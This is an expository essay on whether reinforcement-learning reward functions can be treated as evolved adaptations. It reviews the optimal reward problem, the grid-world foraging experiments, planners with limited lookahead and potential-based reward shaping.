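# Can reward functions be treated as evolved adaptive traits? Single-agent precedents and what populations add

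## Rewards, fitness and what makes a trait adaptive

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that happens to the agent, and the agent learns to make the total large over time. In most engineering work a programmer writes this function, while in animals it evolved.

The liking for sweet food is one example. Sweetness marks ripe fruit, which is rich in energy. An ancestor that enjoyed the taste ate more fruit and, on the usual account, left more offspring, who inherited the liking. The animal did not need to know anything about calories or descendants. It could not perceive either, but it could taste sweetness, which was a good enough guide.

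The same kind of explanation may also apply to an artificial agent's reward function. Since 2009, researchers have run automated searches for reward functions, keeping the ones whose agents do well on a separate measure of success. Others have built simulated worlds in which agents inherit their reward functions, breed and die. Whether either process produces an adaptation depends a good deal on how one defines reward, fitness and selection.

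### How a reward shapes behaviour

At each step, an agent is in some state, which is a summary of everything about its situation that affects what happens next. For a simulated forager, the state might be its position and whether it is hungry. The agent picks an action, such as moving north or eating. It then enters a new state, and the reward function outputs a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities for the actions available in each state. Learning changes the policy but not the reward function.

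The agent's aim is a large total over time, with later rewards counting for less. The usual measure is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. A meal 100 steps away counts for about 37% of a meal now if γ = 0.99, but less than 0.003% if γ = 0.9.

A value function estimates the return to expect from each state if the agent carries on with a given policy. The square next to the food has a high value even though standing there earns nothing, because eating comes next. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. One of the simplest is Q-learning, which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave to their simulated foragers. After each step the agent revises its estimate:

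Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

The bracket holds the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Over thousands of steps, the update spreads value backwards from the food to the squares that lead there, and the agent learns which way to go. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally acts at random in case an action it has not tried is better.

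This mathematics is the same regardless of where r comes from. Singh and colleagues consider this a strength, because the same algorithms can model an animal relieving its thirst and an animal working for electrical stimulation of its brain. It is also a weakness, because it leaves the origin of rewards unexplained.

### Built-in and learned rewards

Psychologists call a reward primary if its effect on the animal is built in, as with a sweet taste, and secondary if the effect is learned, as with the sight of a bakery for someone who has bought cake there. In reinforcement learning, the reward function corresponds to primary reward, so a claim that a reward function evolved is a claim about primary reward. The value function corresponds to secondary reward because it holds learned predictions of primary reward, which guide behaviour before that reward arrives.

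A separate distinction is between extrinsic motivation, doing something for a specific outcome such as food or money, and intrinsic motivation, doing it because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, usually illustrated by exploration and play. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis reject the idea that intrinsic rewards arise inside the agent and extrinsic ones outside. This seems plainly right, because an animal's brain generates all of its reward signals. Even the signal that follows eating depends on how full the animal already is.

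In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence against treating intrinsic rewards as secondary, as if a young animal came to enjoy exploring because exploring had led to food. That view follows from the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, in which all motivation comes from bodily needs, directly or by learned association. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association. Hungry rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. The chance to explore also keeps motivating animals without being paired with a primary reward, whereas a secondary reward loses its effect unless the primary reward it predicts keeps following it.

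Singh and his co-authors conclude that intrinsic rewards are primary, and that evolution probably built them in because exploring and playing helped animals to reproduce. The difference between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is then one of degree. Sex is more directly linked to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it. From here on, "intrinsic reward" means reward for an activity that is only indirectly linked to fitness or to the task.

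### Reward is not fitness

Fitness has two meanings in this literature. A fitness function is a measure that an experimenter writes to score an agent's whole life, and the agent need not have access to it. Reproductive fitness is how fast a type multiplies in a population. It follows from births and deaths, without anyone having to compute it.

Reward can diverge from both fitness and adaptiveness. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) describes simulated organisms that gather energy and divide. Each organism's reward for a step is the change in its energy, plus 0.2 if it divides and minus 0.5 if it starves. Energy passed to the offspring counts as retained, so this transfer does not reduce the parent's reward. Dividing therefore brings an immediate reward, and the organism learns to do it. But repeated division can harm the ecology as a whole, and the reward for a step does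 not include the later harm that step helped to cause.

These organisms also show that the word "inherited" can be misleading. Each is born with a table of action values that can differ between lineages, but the reward rule is the same for all of them. Evolution can therefore change their starting expectations but not their rewards.

### Three conditions for natural selection

Natural selection acts on a trait when individuals differ in it (variation), offspring resemble their parents in it (inheritance), and the differences cause some individuals to leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes or a biological body, so a reward function could in principle meet them.

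*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) describes a simulation of two species of circular agents moving around a walled square. Prey eat food items, and predators eat prey. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of four things: what it has just eaten, how hard it is driving its motors, how close the nearest visible prey is, and how close the nearest visible predator is. Agents inherit these four weights. If a prey agent's weight on predators is negative, seeing one nearby lowers its reward, which is how the model represents fear.

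The founders vary from the start because their weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Mutation maintains this variation by adding random noise, usually small but occasionally large, to the weights each newborn inherits from its parent.

Inheritance holds for the weights and for nothing the parent has learned. Every newborn starts with a randomly initialised neural network as its policy and has to learn from scratch how to move, find food and stay out of trouble. A parent hands down its tastes and none of its skills. This makes the simulation a fairly clean case of evolving rewards, because a lineage cannot do well by passing on good habits directly. (Animals are messier, as they inherit reflexes as well as likes and dislikes.)

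How much an agent reproduces depends on its energy, which it gains from food and loses through movement and basic metabolism. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero, and may die earlier with a probability that depends on its age and energy. The chance of giving birth rises with energy. Prey need roughly 20 to 30 units to breed, and each food item provides one. The reward weights are not part of these rules, so they can affect births and deaths only through the behaviour an agent learns from them. For example, a prey animal with a positive weight on eating learns to seek food, builds up energy and is more likely to breed.

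The hardest part of the last condition to establish is cause. A child copies all four weights from a single parent, so a weight that does nothing can spread because it is inherited with one that helps. A weight can also become common through drift, or random change, which is stronger when few individuals breed. The simulation caps predators at 50 and prey at 450. A weight's spread is therefore weak evidence that it was selected for its effects, and distinguishing selection from these alternatives requires separate tests.

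### Adapted, or only useful

A trait is an adaptation if it exists because it had some effect in earlier bearers that helped them leave descendants. Being useful today is neither necessary nor sufficient. The human liking for sugar probably does more harm than good where sugar is cheap, but it is still an adaptation if the account above is correct. A new trait can also happen to be useful before selection has acted on it, in which case it is not yet an adaptation.

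The founders of the predator simulation illustrate this. The simulation starts with 150 prey whose weights are centred on zero, so about half of them should have a positive weight on eating. That weight is immediately useful to its owner, but it is not yet an adaptation, because a random number generator produced it. By the end of a run, some 470 to 500 prey generations later, Kanagawa and Doya found strongly positive eating weights across the population. The natural explanation by then is that ancestors with such weights ate more and bred more. A late-born agent might have the same eating weight as a founder, but for a different reason.

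A hand-written reward function is in a similar position to the founder's. It may suit the agent very well, but the programmer's foresight explains the fit, and no ancestor of the agent did better by having that reward function.

The word "adaptation" can mislead here because Singh and colleagues use it both for an agent's learning within its own environment and for the adjustment of the reward function to many environments. The reward function exists to guide learning, but only its adjustment across lives can produce an adaptation in the biologist's sense.

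### Learning inside evolution

Learning therefore runs inside evolution, and *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the two processes the inner loop and the outer loop. In the inner loop, an agent spends its life learning to maximise the reward it was born with. In the outer loop, mutation and selection change the rewards the next generation is born with.

Each loop suits a different kind of fact. Singh and colleagues propose that a good reward function captures what holds across all the environments an agent might encounter, while the value function captures what holds only in the one where it lives. Sweet things were nourishing nearly everywhere, so a taste for them was useful to inherit. Which tree is in fruit varies by valley and month, so an animal has to learn it.

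Searching for a reward function this way takes a lot of computation, because an agent has to learn with each candidate for long enough to show how good it is. In one experiment, Singh and his colleagues compared 54,000 candidate rewards, with lifetimes of 10,000 steps in the shorter version. One lifetime per candidate comes to 540 million steps, and each candidate needs more than one because luck and the choice of environment affect the result.

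The loops alternate in a search like this. After a life finishes, the program computes a score, and the search moves on to another life or another candidate. In a simulated population the loops overlap. Births and deaths can occur at any step, so old agents with well-trained policies share the world with newborns that can barely steer.

### What makes a search single-agent

A search through 54,000 rewards involves a population only in an everyday sense, because the candidates never interact. The program gives each reward to a single agent in a randomly chosen environment, lets the agent learn over its lifetime, and scores that lifetime with a fitness function that the experimenters wrote, such as one point for each meal. It repeats this for many environments and averages the scores. One could test the candidates in any order, or on separate computers years apart, and the scores would be the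 same apart from sampling noise.

A reward search is single-agent if each candidate earns its score independently of the others, however many candidates the search keeps and however it generates them. Singh and his colleagues searched a fixed list of candidates, which has variation but no inheritance, because no candidate descends from another. They say their framework is not committed to any specific evolutionary process. Their aim is to find the optimal reward, meaning the reward function that gives a particular learner the highest expected score. Other searches use genetic algorithms, which do have inheritance, because they keep a pool of candidates, copy the best and mutate the copies. These searches resemble a farmer breeding cows for milk yield, since the experimenter's score determines which candidates are copied.

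Population-level evolution begins when agents with inherited rewards affect one another's survival and reproduction. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), which reports an earlier simulation with a single species, describes previous attempts to evolve rewards, including the 2009 work, as single-agent. The simulation replaces central selection with local rules under which each agent lives, breeds or dies according to its own age and energy. Food regrows slowly up to a limit, so what one agent eats is unavailable to its neighbours. A birth succeeds only if there is a free spot near the parent, which makes breeding harder in a crowd.

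Kanagawa and Doya regard this as the more natural way to evaluate an inherited trait, since the result depends on population dynamics. The claim is reasonable, but the designer still influences the result. Instead of scoring the agents, the designer sets the conditions they live under, such as how much energy a meal supplies and how steeply the chance of giving birth rises with energy, and those choices favour some rewards over others.

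Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya's *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* describes a borderline case. It used a small number of robots, each hosting a subpopulation of virtual agents that took turns using its body. Reward functions evolved along with other settings of the learning process, and individuals did not explicitly communicate their fitness for selection. Selection can evidently work without central scoring even when there are few physical bodies. How to classify such a system depends on whether one agent's behaviour changes another's chances of reproducing.

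The answer affects whether there is a best reward function to find. If the learner, the fitness function and the set of environments are fixed, each candidate has a definite expected score, so the search has a definite target even if it never gets there. In a population, the other agents are part of the environment, and they are learning and evolving too. A reward function that raises fitness while it is rare may stop doing so once most of the population has it, which biologists call frequency dependence. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the evolution of reward functions has no clear fixed point to converge to, because the reward function that would serve an individual best changes as the population changes.

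## The optimal reward problem and its first experiments

Singh and colleagues first defined the optimal reward in words, in 2009. A year later Singh and colleagues, with Jonathan Sorg as a new co-author, wrote it as a formula. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

r∗ = arg max 𝔼[F(h)] over all r in R, where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, its settings and the way it represents what it observes. A(r) is that agent with the reward function r.
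- R is the set of candidate reward functions, and r is one of them.
- P is a probability distribution over environments, and e is one environment drawn from it.
- h is a life history, the full record of what the agent observes and does while it learns in e.
- F is the fitness function, which turns a whole history into a single number.
- 𝔼 is the average over two kinds of luck: which environment the agent gets, and what happens to it there.
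- "arg max" picks the candidate with the highest average, and r∗ is that candidate, the optimal reward.

The set of candidate rewards, R, must include a fitness-based reward, which equals each gain in fitness as it occurs. If fitness were the number of offspring, this reward would be 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. The optimal reward in R therefore cannot give lower expected fitness than the fitness-based one. Experiments are needed to find out whether any other reward does better, and by how much.

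The search program estimates this average by simulating many lives. In the Q-learning experiments, it also tried each reward with several learning rates and rates of random exploration and kept the best result, so that each reward was judged with settings that suited it.

### Food, water and a small penalty for thirst

The Hungry-Thirsty world is a 6 by 6 grid divided by walls into four rooms joined by gaps. Food lies in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and neither moves during the agent's life. The agent can eat, drink or move in one of four directions, though moves sometimes fail. Eating relieves hunger for one time step. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each time step, so relief lasts about ten time steps on average. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness is the number of time steps on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking does not add to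 it directly.

The agent learns by Q-learning over a life of 75,000 steps. It perceives its position, its hunger and its thirst, which makes 144 possible states. The reward function depends only on hunger and thirst, so it consists of four numbers, each between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such functions.

Many of them beat every fitness-based reward throughout the agent's life. The weakest of the three classes compared was the simplest, which gives a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise. This is probably because Q-learning starts with all action values close to zero. If hunger gives a small negative reward, the value of each action that fails to produce food drops below zero, so the agent tries the untried actions, which now look better. If hunger gives zero reward, failed actions keep their starting values and the agent has no reason to try others.

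These were the four values of the best reward function:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The thirst penalty is the difference between the two values in the top row, −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. Singh and colleagues leave out the bottom row because the agent is almost always hungry. The 1.0 for being fed and thirsty has little influence, though it oddly seems to imply that thirst makes a meal better. An agent can only be in that state if its thirst returns just as it eats, which should happen at about one meal in ten.

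A penalty of 0.04 makes water attractive before the agent has learned that drinking helps it get food. Under a fitness-based reward, drinking has no value until the agent has eaten and the value of eating has spread back, one update at a time, from the food to the water. With the penalty, a drink immediately improves the reward by 0.04 a step for about ten steps, or roughly 0.4 in total, a little less than a single meal adds.

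Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked, and the best was 0.04. Some other candidates kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but scored badly because the agent did not eat often enough.

A rough calculation shows why. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that food and water are between 5 and 16 steps apart in a 6 by 6 grid of this kind. If they are 16 steps apart, and we ignore discounting and failed moves, the agent reaches the food before its thirst returns on only about 19% of trips (0.9 to the power of 16). On those trips it eats about ten times. That averages 1.9 meals over all trips, which adds about 0.9 more reward per trip than standing at the water. The agent is also thirsty for about eight steps per trip on average. With a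 penalty of 0.04, those steps reduce its reward by 0.3, so it still collects more by going for food. With a penalty of 0.4, they reduce its reward by 3.3, and it collects more by staying at the water, where it goes hungry and earns no fitness. If the food were 5 steps away, going for it would still bring more reward at a penalty of 0.4.

Human designers make this mistake too. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write rewards for a modified version of the task. One gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1.0 for being neither, so the thirst penalty for a hungry agent was 0.55. On a 4 by 4 grid, this reward produced the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners. When they were in opposite corners, the policy that earned the most reward kept the agent hungry at the water.

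Since the reward function cannot refer to position, the agent has to learn where things are. Singh and colleagues show the policy of one trained agent, which walks up and down the corridor between food and water. Its choices are mostly correct elsewhere in the two rooms that hold food and water, but mostly random in the other two rooms, where it had little experience. If one thinks of the reward as inherited, this agent inherits the fact that thirst is slightly bad and learns the route for its own world.

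The winning reward was the best of 3,240 candidates, but *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) found rewards that did better on the same task, using a genetic search that was not limited to a fixed list of values.

### Boxes that start out empty

Thirst interferes with eating from the start of the agent's life. The Boxes experiment instead tests whether a search will favour a reward for something that has no use until halfway through life.

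The grid is the same, but two of its corners now hold boxes. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. A closed box contains food, which escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat on the step right after opening it. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one to fitness. The reward can depend on hunger and the state of the two boxes, but not on the agent's location. The search covered 54,000 candidate reward functions.

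In the constant condition, closed boxes always contain food and a life lasts 10,000 steps. In the step condition a life lasts 20,000 steps and there is no food before step 10,000, so for half its life the agent cannot raise its fitness whatever it does. Singh and colleagues give the full set of winning values:

| Situation | Best reward, constant | Best reward, step | Best fitness-based reward, step |
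|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the step condition, a hungry agent normally receives a reward of −0.05 per step, or −0.01 when a box is half-open, so opening a box is worth 0.04 more than doing anything else, even if the box is empty. During the half of its life without food, the agent learns where the boxes are, how to get from one to the other and how to open them. When food appears, it is already opening boxes regularly and only has to learn to eat at the right moment. Its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 on.

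The best fitness-based reward gives the agent nothing to learn from in that first half, because it is −0.01 at every step, wherever the agent is and whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of these rewards is worth −1, so all the action values drift towards −1 and the agent doesn't learn to prefer the boxes. After step 10,000 it still has to discover that opening a box leads to food, and its fitness climbs slowly at first.

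Under the best reward, the agent runs back and forth and eats from both boxes, while under the fitness-based reward it mostly loiters near one box and waits for it to close. As with thirst, the incentive can be too strong. Under some candidate rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

The table shows that the search rewarded play more in the constant condition than in the step condition, even though the step condition offers nothing but play for 10,000 steps. When the other box is already open, opening a closed one is worth 0.25 in the constant condition (0.2 against −0.05) and only 0.04 in the step condition. The size of a reward is evidently a poor guide to how much the rewarded activity contributes to fitness.

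### A forager with a faulty model

Both experiments used Q-learning in Markovian worlds, where the agent's current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. In 2010 Singh and colleagues added an experiment that used a different learning algorithm in a non-Markovian world.

The new world is a 3 by 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only when standing on the same square. After the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The world is non-Markovian because the agent's past visits help determine where the worm can be, but its current observation doesn't include them. For example, if the agent has just found one corridor empty, the worm must be in one of the other two.

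The agent is model-based, meaning that it learns how the world works and then plans. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, treats those frequencies as probabilities, and after every step computes the best policy under this model. The model wrongly treats the current observation as the whole state, so it predicts worms in places where the agent found them earlier. It also treats untried actions as having no effect, which gives the agent no reason to try them.

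The candidate rewards had two parts:

r(s, a) = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The second part is 0.5 for something the agent did two steps ago and 0.99 for something it did 100 steps ago, so a positive β₂ pays the agent for doing what it has not done lately. The search looked for the best balance between β₁ and β₂. These are the average results over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each:

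| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (not done lately) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime, far fewer than an agent moving at random, because it got stuck acting on its false predictions. The best reward function put nearly seven times as much weight on actions the agent had not taken for a while as on eating. This kept the agent moving through the corridors, where it ate a worm about every 24 steps. Its model was still wrong, but the reward for neglected actions outweighed the model's errors. Some reward for eating was still necessary, since without it the agent would eat a worm only when it had not done so for a while.

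This is the clearest demonstration in the two papers that a reward can make up for a defect in the learner. It is weaker evidence that curiosity emerges from a search. Singh and colleagues chose the second term because they reasoned that systematic exploration would help in this world, and the search then determined its weight. They relied less on such foresight for the box rewards, although they still chose to let the reward depend on the state of the boxes.

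### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward on one continuum

These results are the experimental evidence for the view that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, or, as Singh and colleagues describe it, lie on a continuum. A single search with a single criterion produced rewards for eating, for opening empty boxes and for doing neglected things, and nothing in the resulting reward functions distinguishes intrinsic values from extrinsic ones. The activities differ only in how directly they lead to fitness, though Barto and colleagues add that the complexity of the link also matters.

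The labels in the 2009 paper support this view, perhaps unintentionally. Singh and colleagues call the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Yet neither activity adds to fitness, and the agent must do both before it can eat. In the constant condition, opening a box is if anything more closely linked to eating, since the agent can eat on the next step, while after drinking it may have to walk 16 steps first. The labels seem to reflect psychologists' habit of treating thirst as a bodily need and handling objects as play. Under the definition used here, an intrinsic reward is one for an activity only indirectly linked to fitness, so both rewards are intrinsic.

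The continuum is less convincing in these simulations than in animals. The experimenters defined each meal as a point of fitness, so eating counts directly as fitness and differs in kind from everything else. In animals, even eating and sex are only steps towards leaving descendants. Singh and colleagues accept that this means every primary reward in an animal could, strictly speaking, count as intrinsic.

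### What was not evolutionary

These papers present reward search as a model of evolution, but their searches had few of evolution's features. The 2009 search scored every candidate on its list, however badly similar candidates had done. Singh and colleagues explain that they were interested in the rewards themselves, not in finding them efficiently. Neither search bred new candidates from old ones, though the 2010 foraging search sampled some regions more finely than others. The winning reward in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment was on the list before any agent had lived, so its success doesn't explain why it existed, only why the researchers selected it.

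Agents also did not die when they failed. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, an agent that never found food lived for the same 75,000 steps as one that ate often, and neither left offspring. Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function, using meals as a stand-in for reproduction, and they note that they could just as well have scored the agent on procreating. They also tuned the environment, setting the chance of a box closing at 0.1 so that visiting both boxes would be better than waiting at one. They chose the candidate reward values after some experience with rewards in that environment.

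The optimal reward problem can be defined without evolution. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, restates the definition for an engineer building one agent for one environment, with the engineer's goals in place of fitness. A distribution of environments becomes a single environment in which a random draw at the start determines what kind of world the agent is in. The two versions are equivalent, so solving the problem is not by itself evidence that anything evolved.

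This matters when researchers use the framework to explain why animals or people have the feelings they do. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) searched for rewards that depend partly on prior expectations and on comparison with a desired level. Agents with such rewards learned faster but were less happy, if reward is taken as a measure of happiness. The paper suggests this may be why people are prone to endless wanting. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) places the original framework among a growing number of methods for searching for or learning rewards, most of which involve no claim about animals.

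Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, added a term for pain, which lowers the reward when the agent infers from recent disappointments that it is probably in pain. They searched 312,130 reward functions in each of two grid worlds. In the world where food stayed put, agents rewarded only for food spent an average of 1,859 of their 2,500 steps at it. Adding pain raised this to 2,280, but a reward based only on comparison with a desired level reached 2,272. Quite different feelings can solve the same problem almost equally well, and this kind of search cannot show which of them a real lineage would have acquired.

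## Why the best reward differs from fitness when the learner is limited

Other rewards repeatedly outperform a fitness-based reward, even though the fitness-based reward matches the agent's score exactly. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attribute the difference to the agent's limitations.

An agent's rule for choosing actions can depend on everything that has happened so far. If its reward were fitness itself, an agent without limitations would find and follow the rule with the highest expected fitness, so no other reward could improve on that. A limited agent falls short of this rule, and a different reward may lead it to behaviour with higher expected fitness than it would reach if rewarded for fitness directly.

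In 2010, Sorg and his co-authors conjectured that an unlimited agent can't do better than with fitness as its reward. Sorg asserted this in his thesis a year later, on the grounds that an unlimited agent is optimal by definition. The argument does not prove that a limited agent will do better with a different reward, which is an empirical claim. As Sorg points out, an agent that is bad at maximising fitness will generally be bad at maximising other things too.

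### A planner that looks two steps ahead

A small example shows how a reward that differs from fitness can help. An agent stands at the entrance to a one-way corridor. A step left adds 0.1 to its fitness and returns it to the entrance. The first two steps right add nothing, and the third adds 1 and returns it to the entrance. Going left therefore yields 0.1 fitness per step, while going right yields about 0.33.

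The agent has a correct model of this world but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It takes the first step of the best plan and then plans again. With a discount factor of 0.5, a planner that looks two steps ahead compares these values:

| Plan | Fitness-based reward | With 0.3 added for the first step right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Left, right | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0.30 |

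Under the fitness-based reward, the planner goes left forever because the large payoff is one step too far away for it to plan for. With the addition, it goes right and collects the payoff of 1. A planner that looks three steps ahead needs no addition, because it values three steps right at 0.25 and three steps left at 0.175.

The addition also has to suit the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, "left, right" is worth 0.37 and "right, right" is worth 0.30. The agent steps left, planning to go right next, but then makes the same plan again and so never goes right. The addition would have to be more than 1 to change this, whereas with a discount factor of 0.5 anything above 0.2 is enough.

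### What the argument assumes

The claim that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward assumes, among other things, that the agent and the fitness function weigh the future in the same way. If the agent in the corridor had a discount factor of 0.3, it would go left even with unlimited foresight, because going left forever would be worth 0.14 to it and going right 0.09. A different reward would raise its fitness, even though nothing is wrong with its planning.

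Sorg also assumes that the agent can observe whatever fitness depends on. This makes the agent's reward and the designer's goals easier to compare, but Sorg notes that the optimal reward problem does not require it. Animals cannot observe everything their fitness depends on, so even an animal that learned perfectly would need a reward for something other than descendants.

The environment must also respond only to the agent's actions. If other agents could recognise its reward function and treat the agent differently because of it, a reward that differs from fitness might increase fitness even for a perfect optimiser.

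Finally, the argument ignores the work needed to construct the reward function. Sorg illustrates the problem with a reward function that gives 0 for the best action in each situation and −1 for any other. An agent that looks one step ahead will then behave perfectly, but only because someone has already worked out the best action in every situation and stored the answers in the reward function. The claim that a reward makes up for a limitation is therefore only interesting if the reward is simple.

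Finding a good reward also takes computing time. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) compared two ways of using the same amount of it in a small foraging world. One kind of agent spent all of it on planning, while the other planned less deeply and spent the rest on improving its own reward. The agents that improved their rewards did better when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the agents that only planned did better, and they behaved optimally when they planned 11 steps ahead. An agent that inherits its reward doesn't have to spend its own computing time searching for one, because earlier generations have already done the search.

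### Varying the limitation

Sorg and his co-authors tested the argument by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. They used the world of three dead-end corridors described earlier, but let the agent see the worm from anywhere. The reward again combined a term for eating with a term for taking actions the agent had not taken recently. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best balance between the two terms, then measured the result over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

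At depth 0 the reward made no difference, because an agent that does not plan ignores it and moves at random. At depth 8 or more the agent could always plan as far as the worm, and no reward beat the fitness-based one. A better reward helped most at intermediate depths, where it sometimes helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning. When the worm is out of range, all plans look equally worthless under the fitness-based reward, so the agent wanders at random. The reward for neglected actions instead makes it search the corridors systematically until the worm comes within range.

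With the same kind of reward, the earlier agent that could not see the worm from a distance ate one about every 13 steps in these longer runs, compared with about every 9 for an agent that remembered which corridors it had already checked. The reward therefore made up for much of the missing memory, but partly because the reward function has a memory of its own. To reward neglected actions, it must record when the agent last took each one, which is a kind of memory the planner lacks.

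A third experiment gave the agent a model that was wrong in one place. The direct route between two feeding spots ran through a dark room whose two squares the agent could not tell apart. Under the fitness-based reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The best reward included a heavy penalty for events that the model predicted badly. With that reward, the agent took the longer route and ate about 90, almost as many as the best possible agent that avoids the room.

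Sorg's thesis adds an experiment on lifespan. A Q-learning agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 points of fitness each, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 point each. Fishing is harder to learn because the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, and learning this takes about 12,000 steps.

For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function gave a large reward for eating worms and a large penalty for eating fish, the reverse of their fitness values. The agent had time to learn to fish but not to make up for what it would lose while learning. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favoured fish and strongly penalised eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait. Sorg also tested rewards that added the same constant, positive or negative, to every fitness value. With the best of those, agents did not switch to fishing until lives reached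 40,000 steps. Fishing was worthwhile only in long lives because the agent learned slowly, and a faster learner could have benefited from it much sooner.

### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards by hand to speed up learning, was common before anyone had defined the optimal reward problem, and it can go wrong. Sorg recalls a simulated cyclist that rode in circles because it received a bonus for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away.

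Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of addition that avoids this problem:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ (phi) is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as one that rises as the agent nears its goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives F on top of its ordinary reward. F is usually a bonus when the agent moves to a state with a higher potential, and a penalty when it moves back.

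Over n steps, the discounted additions come to:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, because each enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over an endless life, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. It changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that additions of any other form may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with an earlier version of the main result in 1975.

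Shaping can still speed up learning because the agent gets useful feedback long before it reaches the goal. For a Q-learning agent, shaping has the same effect as starting the action values at the potential Φ instead of zero, so a good potential provides a good first guess of those values. The gain may be small in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, found only a marginal increase in learning speed, although potential-based shaping was less sensitive to the size of the bonus than ordinary reward additions were.

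Shaping can also help the two-step planner in the corridor. Let the potential be 0.8 on the square just before the payoff and zero elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second step to the right earns a bonus of 0.4, and the third incurs a penalty of 0.8. "Right, right" is now worth 0.2, which beats 0.15 for "left, left", so the agent goes right. The discounted additions cancel over the whole trip (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0), so the agent now follows the best policy, which shaping has not changed.

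Sorg proves that this holds more generally. For a planner with a correct model whose only limitation is a short horizon, the potential accounts for the rewards beyond the horizon. If the potential equals the true value of each state, the planner acts optimally, so no other reward can do better.

Other limitations may call for more than shaping. A potential leaves the best policy as the target, which doesn't help much if the agent cannot carry out that policy. In the dark room and in the shorter fishing lives, the best reward gave the agent a different target that it could reach. Potentials also cannot correct errors in the middle of a plan, because their total effect depends only on where the plan starts and ends.

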